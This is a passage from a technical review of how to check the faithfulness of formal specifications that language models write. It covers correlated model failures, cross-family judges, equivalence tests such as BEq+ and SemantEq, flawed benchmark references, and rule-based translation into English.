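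The mathematics behind such results needs no contact between the teams and no shared training. It depends only on some inputs being harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the theory. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives:

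$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. When difficulty varies between inputs, the variance is positive, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose an easy input and a hard input occur equally often, and that no program fails on the easy one while 40% of programs fail on the hard one. Programs then fail 20% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 4% of the time. But they never fail together on the easy input and do so 16% of the time on the hard one, which averages to 8%. This is twice the rate expected under independence, even though the programmers had no influence on each other.

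Now suppose the programs come from two families, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

If both families find the same input hard, the rate is still 8%. If the input that is hard for A is easy for B, and vice versa, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Mixing families therefore helps to the extent that they find different inputs hard.

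For specifications, each requirement takes the place of an input. A requirement that involves subtraction of natural numbers is probably hard for every family, because both people and models misread Lean's notation. A second family is more likely to catch a mistake that comes from one developer's faulty training examples.

### N-version programming with language models

Two groups recently repeated this kind of experiment with language models as the programmers.

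In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Votes among three raised this to 90%, and votes among five to 91%.

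To separate diversity from quality, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain the votes achieved:

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Three programs from one model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have produced, while a group from mixed models achieved 44%. Changing the programming language achieved 37%, and changing the prompt style made little difference.

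These figures may understate what a thorough mix could do, because a "mixed" group of five could contain four programs from one model. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 98%. When the added model is weaker, its lower quality can outweigh the benefit of diversity.

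Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, compared with 72% on edge cases. This is discouraging for specifications because their subtle errors often involve edge cases, such as a withdrawal larger than the balance or an average over an empty list.

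Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault, which was to use overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignore how the values were arranged on it. Such differences can help a formal comparison, because two specifications that express one misconception in different ways are usually not equivalent, so the solver will reject them.

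Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas the multiple-choice studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues found more overlap among accurate models. The studies used different measures and tasks. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weaker models share simple errors that stronger ones avoid, such as choosing an algorithm that is too slow. It is therefore unclear whether future models will share more or fewer of their formalization errors.

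Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reran the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original requirements document. They used five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

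The main shared error was geometric. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that covers them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest covering circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this error would wrongly decide that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

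This error appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages. Among pairs of failing programs from the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. Agent systems correspond only roughly to developers, but using different systems again reduced the overlap and left most of it.

Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting removed individual errors well but left the shared circle error. The worst groups of three still failed on 419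 inputs, probably the ones that expose that error.

### Mixing families in formalization

Studies of formalization that mix model families mostly do so in supporting tasks rather than in the translation itself. In the Texas experiments, each repair began with a diagnosis of the step that had gone wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues reran the GPT-5.2 repairs, using Claude Opus 4.6 only for the diagnosis.

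| Rules | GPT-5.2 diagnoses | Claude Opus 4.6 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, pass the formal comparison | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, pass the formal comparison | 78.9% | 94.7% |
| Traffic, model calls per successful repair | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| Wildlife, model calls per successful repair | 26.4 | 6.1 |

This experiment tests diagnosis but not back-translation, because GPT-5.2 wrote every formalization, back-translation and repair. It therefore doesn't show whether the second model family would interpret a formula differently when translating it into English.

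Even for diagnosis, the gain may have little to do with differences between families. GPT-5.2 identified the first formalization as the faulty step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife ones. Amrollahi and colleagues had prompted it to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they instead prompted it to consider all the steps together, the share fell from 84% to 9% on the traffic rules they retested, and from 96% to 16% on the wildlife rules. With the reworded prompt, GPT-5.2 might have achieved much of Claude's improvement, but they report no repair runs that test this.

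Faithfulness also improved less than agreement did. With Claude diagnosing, 12 more rules passed in each body of law. But the number of rules whose English had drifted from the original, by the language-inference measure, fell only from 26 to 22 of the 150 traffic rules and from 18 to 17 of the 76 wildlife rules. Although the measure is noisy and misses hidden errors, these results suggest that many of the additional passes came from making the later steps consistent, without correcting any visible drift.

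The two direct judges in *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, also came from different families. Across all the systems that both judges graded, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 approved 1,326 statements and Gemini approved 1,309 of those (98.7%). Requiring Gemini's approval as well therefore changed the result for only 17 statements.

This agreement could mean that nearly everything GPT-5.2 approved was right, or that Gemini missed the same errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not independent confirmation, because different models' errors are correlated. Their expert audit gives limited evidence of how strongly. The expert found 3 unfaithful statements among the 70 that both models had approved, and also scored 2 that only GPT-5.2 had approved. Even if both of those were unfaithful, Gemini caught only 2 of the 5 errors in the audit that GPT-5.2 had missed.

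One judge did sometimes reject a faulty statement that the other passed. One requirement was to show that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies both conditions, but it does not contain the identity. Gemini gave the Lean statement 10 out of 10, and one of the three human reviewers also gave it full marks. GPT-5.2 gave it 6, which was low enough to reject it.

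Claude Sonnet 5, from a third family, disagreed more often. It rejected 11 of the 131 statements that Zhang and colleagues' own agent had written and both other judges had approved. At the error rate the expert found, about 6 of the 131 would be unfaithful, so some of Sonnet's rejections were probably false alarms.

GPT-5.2 showed little sign of favouring its own developer's model. Of the statements that compiled, it accepted 88% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 87% of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is weaker evidence than the tests by Goel and colleagues, because nobody knows how many of the compiled statements were faithful.

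The study also shows that how two model families are combined can matter as much as which families are used. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed 69 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the same statements and could see Claude's findings. If only one of them found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision after a discussion round. The table also includes a separate run with GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

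| Who decides that a statement is wrong | Unfaithful statements caught | Faithful statements left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone | 46 of 57 | 8 of 12 |
| Both models, after discussion | 47 of 57 | 8 of 12 |
| Either model, without discussion | 54 of 57 | 5 of 12 |

After discussion, two model families did no better than one. Across all the reviews in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol kept its earlier view in 27 of 28 discussed cases, so Claude's objections rarely changed anything. Letting either model reject a statement caught seven more errors but also raised three more false alarms. Claude may have found errors that GPT-6.1 Sol tends to miss, or it may just have been stricter. Zhang and colleagues don't report Claude's results separately, so we can't tell which.

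### An experiment that crosses the families

None of these studies compares how often a back-translator hides a formalizer's errors when the two come from the same model family and when they come from different ones. In the closest attempts, the run of claimcheck with Gemini in both roles had no formalizer, and the judges in *Beyond Compilation* did not translate anything back into English. The claim that a back-translator from another family is safer therefore rests on analogy with question-answering and programming.

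A direct test needs at least two formalizers and two back-translators. Suppose families A and B each formalize a large set of requirements, and people identify the unfaithful results. Both back-translators then describe every unfaithful specification, and one fixed comparer, preferably a person or a model from a third family, compares the descriptions with the requirements. The false-accept rates might look like this:

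| | Back-translator A | Back-translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by formalizer A | 50% | 35% |
| Errors made by formalizer B | 40% | 30% |

If we tested only formalizer A, switching to back-translator B would appear to prove the value of a different family, because false acceptances fall by 15 points. But B also does better on its own family's errors, by 10 points. Most of the improvement comes from B being the better reader of formal text. The part due to a shared family is half the difference between the two improvements:

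$$\frac{(r_{AA} - r_{AB}) - (r_{BA} - r_{BB})}{2} = \frac{15 - 10}{2} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The first letter in each subscript stands for the formalizer and the second for the back-translator. Given these numbers, a developer using formalizer B should keep back-translator B, even though both come from the same family.

The real effect could be much larger or close to zero. As a rough guide, about 200 errors from each formalizer would usually be enough to detect a family effect of 10 points, while detecting one of 2.5 points could take thousands. Sorting the errors by type would make the result more useful, because a second family might well catch an omitted clause that the first tends to overlook but still describe Lean's truncated subtraction as "minus".

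## Can human-written references or rule-based translators replace the second model?

Two alternatives avoid asking a second model what a specification means. A program can use formal logic to compare the new specification with a human-written reference formalization, if one exists. Otherwise, a rule-based translator can describe the specification in English without guessing what its author wanted. References give much stronger evidence than a round trip, but they are scarce and often wrong. Rule-based translators have limited coverage and can still print a misleading symbol.

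### Comparing two formal statements

Researchers compare a new statement with the reference by trying to prove each from the other, but they limit which proofs count. Without a limit, the test would be too easy for theorems to pass, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent, as with the extreme value theorem earlier.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, proposed a test called BEq, which accepts two Lean statements as equivalent if a language model can convert each into the other using only eleven basic proof commands. In one example, one statement says that a finite group has an even number of elements, and the other says that this number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. Lean doesn't treat these conditions as identical, but a fact from its library connects them, so BEq accepts the pair. On 200 pairs labelled by experts,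 every pair BEq accepted was equivalent, and its verdict was right for 90.5% of them overall.

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEq+, a version of the equivalence check that removes the language model. BEq+ assumes one statement and tries a fixed series of strategies to prove the other, then does the same in reverse. It was tested on ProofNetVerif, which contains 3,752 Lean statements that language models wrote for undergraduate exercises. Each comes with the English exercise, a reference statement and a human judgement of whether the model's statement is faithful. People judged 1,142 of the models' statements faithful.

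BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. These figures imply that it accepted about 550 faithful statements and 11 of the 2,610 unfaithful ones, so r was about 0.4%. But it also rejected more than half of the faithful statements. Recall was 62.5% for short references and 29.6% for long ones, since a long statement has more clauses to match. With a prior of 0.7, about 55% of the statements that BEq+ rejects would be faithful, so a rejection is weak evidence that a statement is unfaithful. BEq+ is more useful for ranking formalizers, since its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings across 65 combinations of model and method.

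One of BEq+'s false acceptances involves Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are integers. In the reference statement, if one ordinary integer divides another among the Gaussian integers, it also divides it among the ordinary integers. In the model's statement, the assumption and the conclusion are both that a divides b. BEq+ accepted the model's statement because its simplification commands could easily prove each statement from the other.

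Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, address this problem by deciding in advance which steps a proof may take. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken a statement, for example by dropping a clause. Their program then reads the finished proof and rejects it if the other statement did no real work. They compared it with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif:

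| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Odds multiplier for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 228 of 369 (62%) | 10 of 934 (1.1%) | 58 |
| SemantEq | 242 of 369 (66%) | 0 of 934 | probably above 200 |

The best round trip described so far had a multiplier of about 17, but that was for planted errors, whereas here the models made the errors themselves.

These figures depend on relabelling. Li and colleagues relabelled 102 of the 471 equivalent pairs as non-equivalent. They singled out 88 of the 102 because their own programs had failed to accept them, which could make the results look better than they should, though recall rose by about as much for BEq+ as for SemantEq. The original labels weren't necessarily wrong. People had judged whether each statement matched the English, whereas Li and colleagues judged whether it matched the reference, and two statements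 can both be fair readings of one sentence without being equivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) judges the same pairs by an intermediate standard, whether a single English statement could faithfully describe both.

A language model can still help to find the proofs, as long as it doesn't decide which ones count. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol try to prove each direction for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. Under the two most permissive prompts, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the non-equivalent pairs. Lean accepted those proofs, but a separate auditing program rejected all of them. Under the best prompt, the auditing program approved 330 of the equivalent pairs (81%), compared with 266 for the search without a model. A stronger prover should therefore raise the acceptance rate without loosening the standard. The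 standard isn't perfect, because an allowed rewrite can sometimes connect two unrelated theorems through a fact in the library.

### Hidden references for programs

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to software with a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. For each task, a model reads an English description, writes a Lean specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference that it did not see while writing. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed every step for 1 of the 161 tasks.

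People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each CLEVER reference and another 15 reviewing a colleague's, or more than 100 hours for the whole set. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer coding agents on the benchmark and still found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, about half. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 tasks.

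The errors mostly caused the benchmark to reject valid specifications. In its first run, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that the audit counted as valid. Of the 70 with a sound reference and helper definitions, 58 passed the equivalence test, compared with 1 of the 77 where these were flawed. To pass against a flawed reference, a specification usually has to contain the same flaw.

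Human and model errors seem to overlap less than the errors of two models do, which is a good reason to prefer a human reference, even an imperfect one. In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the author got a detail of Lean wrong, such as writing "P and Q" where the task needed "if P, then Q", or misjudging how Lean groups operators. Claude made almost no errors of this kind, and its faults were mostly missing constraints. Claude also classified the errors, and each agent judged whether its own specifications were valid, so some of Claude's misconceptions could have gone unnoticed. However, Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results, and the other two agents independently judged the reference faulty in 76 and 62 of the 81 tasks with a flawed reference or helper.

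An "and" in place of an "if" can also make the equivalence test meaningless. Suppose the task is to find the largest element of a list, and the reference requires that the list is not empty *and* that the result is its largest element. No program can satisfy this when the list is empty. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

$$\forall f:\ \bigl(\forall x:\ P(f,x)\bigr) \leftrightarrow \bigl(\forall x:\ Q(f,x)\bigr)$$

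where f is a program, x is an input, and P and Q are the two specifications. If no program can satisfy either specification on every input, both sides are false for every f and the theorem holds. A specification that requires a non-empty list and its *smallest* element would therefore pass. Sosso and colleagues found two empty equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications separately on each input would expose the difference between largest and smallest.

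In another 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the English allowed a different reading, most often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. To address this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 tasks where it had not yet matched the reference. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote were equivalent to the reference. A reference represents one person's interpretation, so when the requirement is ambiguous, a mismatch is a reason to ask whoever wrote the requirement what they meant.

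Verina, the other main Lean benchmark of this kind, is less strict about proof. As Sosso and colleagues describe it, a prover based on a language model tries to show that the new specification is neither weaker nor stronger than the reference. The prover seldom reaches an answer, so the benchmark usually relies on test cases and generated inputs. A good specification can pass without a difficult equivalence proof, but so can a wrong one that differs from the reference only on untested inputs. The formalizer that Wang and colleagues trained with test-based rewards scored 91.9% on Verina, whereas Claude's specifications matched the reference in at most 67 of CLEVER's 161 tasks. Much of that gap could come from CLEVER's faulty references and stricter test.

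### How errors in references weaken the check

Mathematical references have similar problems. Poiroux and colleagues examined the existing Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, the source of the exercises in ProofNetVerif, and found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries (31.8%). They went through the set three times. Each time, they read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran an automated prover to see whether any of its proofs exploited a flaw they had missed while reading. They used the corrected statements as references only after these checks.

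In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean could confirm a fault such as a counterexample or an impossible hypothesis. The warning count isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. The list of faults is also incomplete, because the checkers can't tell whether a statement leaves out part of the original problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao note that people were still finding errors in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release.

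One faulty reference in ProofNet concerns a linear map on a vector space V. The exercise says that V is finite-dimensional, but the Lean statement leaves this out. A strict equivalence test may reject a formalization that correctly includes the condition, because it is a weaker theorem than the reference, but the test accepts one that repeats the omission.

To roughly estimate the effect of wrong references, take the BEq+ rates in the table above. Suppose that 32% of references are wrong, that every faithful specification fails against a wrong reference, and that 5% of unfaithful specifications repeat the reference's mistake. Then *a* falls from 0.62 to 0.42, *r* rises from 0.011 to 0.023, and the odds multiplier drops from 58 to 18. With a prior of 0.7, an accepted specification would still be faithful with probability 0.98, so even a fairly unreliable set of references can be a useful filter.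 Its main drawback is that it rejects many faithful specifications.

Training data could push that 5% much higher. A formalizer that has memorised a published reference will reproduce its mistakes, so the two will share errors even though a person wrote the reference, and the comparison will pass. CLEVER hides its references during the test, but anyone can download them with the benchmark. Poiroux and colleagues point out that Lean Workbook's developers had trained their own model on miniF2F and ProofNet. To limit such overlap, Poiroux's team also built a benchmark from six research projects that began after the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

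### What a reference can be used for

The more basic limit is that a reference exists only where someone has already written the specification. *VERINA* (2025) criticises CLEVER because a developer with a sound and complete specification would use it instead of generating another. This criticism is right for everyday use, and it also applies to Verina's own references.

References are still valuable for measuring how well other checks work. ProofNetVerif contains 2,610 unfaithful statements that language models wrote themselves, the kind of material most tests of the round trip lack. These statements could supply the errors for the model-family experiment proposed earlier. Most come from models of GPT-4o's generation or earlier, so the resulting rates might not apply to current formalizers, but the comparison would take few resources to run.

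A human-written reference specification tests the formalizer by showing what the requirement should have become, while a human-written *description* of a specification tests the back-translator by showing what the formal text means in English. Suppose an expert describes the ordering-only sorting contract as "the output is in increasing order, but may contain different elements". A back-translator that writes "sorts the list" has failed on this contract. If it gives the right description, we know it can translate this contract, but that doesn't help us decide whether the next contract is faithful.

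A new specification has no human-written description to use as a reference. The original requirement is also human-written English, but it records what somebody wanted, which may not match what the specification means. An expert could replace the second model by writing a description of the new specification, but anyone able to do that could compare the specification with the requirement directly.

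### Translating by rule

A rule-based translator can describe any specification that its grammar covers, whether or not anybody has seen it before. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, describes one called Informath, which translates formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. Suppose a Lean theorem says that every integer divisible by 6 is divisible by 3. The translation takes four steps:

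1. A converter rewrites the theorem in Dedukti, a very small formal language that can represent statements from Lean and other proof assistants.
2. A symbol table supplies wording for each formal name. For the divisibility relation, it lists "#1 divides #2" and "#2 is divisible by #1", where the numbers mark the slots for the two integers.
3. A grammar fills the slots, adds phrases such as "for all integers n" and gives each word its correct form.
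4. Further rules shorten the result, for example by turning "x is even or x is odd" into "x is even or odd". Informath then ranks the possible versions, penalising long and ambiguous ones.

The main rule in this process translates a formal name c applied to the arguments a₁ to aₙ:

$$T\bigl(c(a_1, \dots, a_n)\bigr) = \{\, p(t_1, \dots, t_n) \;:\; p \in W(c) \text{ and } t_i \in T(a_i) \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

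Here T gives the set of possible translations of an expression, and W(c) is the set of phrasings that the table allows for c. Informath picks one of those phrasings and fills it with translations of the arguments, adding nothing else. Given the ordering-only sorting contract, a translator of this kind cannot write that the output keeps the input's elements, because no part of the formula would produce those words. It also has no learned expectations about sorting programs to share with the formalizer.

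The people who write the rules can make mistakes, but they can check a table entry once and rely on it in every later translation. A language model may mistranslate a symbol in one statement after translating it correctly in another. This advantage of rules disappears if the formalizer's own model writes the table. Ranta reports early experiments in which a language model produces the symbol table along with the formal proof, and says that someone must check the table independently. Otherwise, a model that translates Lean's `1/3` as one third could put that error into the table, and the rules would repeat it in every translation.

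Names need similar care, because a table entry that renders the faulty predicate `is_sorted` as "X is sorted" would hide the fault as effectively as a careless model would. Informath could also translate the faulty definition into a separate sentence, but the comparer would have to notice that the sentence mentions only the first two elements.

Accurate rules can also mislead when a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. Lean gives every real number a square root and, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, sets the square root of −1 to 0. It does the same for every other negative number. Consider this statement:

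$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}:\quad \sqrt{x} = 0 \;\rightarrow\; x = 0$$

The formula above is true on paper, because readers assume that x is not negative. In Lean it is false, because the square root of −4 is 0 but −4 is not 0. A rule that prints Lean's square root function as √ produces this same formula, so the comparer does not detect the error. Such rules can also hide Lean's conventions for division by zero and subtraction of natural numbers.

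This is the same failure as with a language model, but it is easier to repair. Someone who knows the convention can change the table entry to "the square root of X, or 0 if X is negative", and every later translation will include the warning. This makes the English clumsier, because the extra words appear even where X is obviously positive.

Informath gives up fluency in places to avoid ambiguity. Ranta found that readers disagree about whether "every number is not even" means that no number is even or only that some number isn't, so Informath writes "it is not the case that every number is even". Long specifications full of such phrases could tire the person doing the comparison, who may then judge more leniently.

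Coverage is a bigger obstacle. Informath can express any statement in Dedukti, but Ranta calls full coverage of ordinary mathematical language "still a far-away goal". Statements converted automatically from Lean and other systems are often so long that they read much worse than statements written directly in Dedukti. The formal code for one advanced textbook was rewritten by hand to avoid this. Dafny contracts would need their own converter. Ranta gives no figures for how often readers catch a wrong specification from its translation, so there is no *a* or *r* to compare with those for language models.

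A rule-based translator also helps only in a text comparison. Informath can parse English as well as produce it, and by design each English version it generates has the original formula as its meaning:

$$\mathrm{NLG}(t) \subseteq \{\, t' : \mathrm{semantics}(t') = t \,\}$$

Here t is a formula in the grammar's basic form, and NLG(t) is the set of English versions the program generates from it. A formal comparison that used these rules in both directions would therefore accept every specification, including unfaithful ones.

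### Starting from a formal expression

Karia and colleagues (2025) reverse the order of the round trip. A program generates a formal expression, a model describes it in English, and the model then translates the description back without seeing the original. A solver compares the two expressions. Because the test starts from a formal expression, the correct answer is known and nobody has to write a reference. The program can also generate new expressions indefinitely, so a model can't pass by reproducing memorized answers.

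This is the second half of a formal comparison, with a generated expression in place of the formalizer's output. A failure means that the description or the translation back lost some meaning. If a model fails on 20% of generated expressions, a formal comparison that uses it will probably reject a similar share of faithful specifications of the same complexity. Developers could measure this failure rate before relying on the model.

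A pass is less informative, because two errors can cancel out. If a model describes Lean's `1/3` as "one third" and then formalizes "one third" as `1/3`, the two expressions match exactly even though the English description is wrong. The test misses this error because the correct answer is known only for the formal text.

Having a rule-based translator write the description is one way to separate the two steps. If its rules are right, any failure must come from the formalizer. Informath can already produce pairs of formal and English statements. Ranta reports that training a small language model on these pairs clearly improved the model's translations into the proof assistant Agda.

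Neither version tests how well a model understands a requirement that a person wrote. A description of a generated expression has to convey the whole formula, so it states every condition. People writing requirements leave out what they think is obvious, use words in more than one sense, and sometimes ask for something they don't want. A model could translate every generated expression perfectly and still respond to "sort the list" with a contract that allows an empty output.
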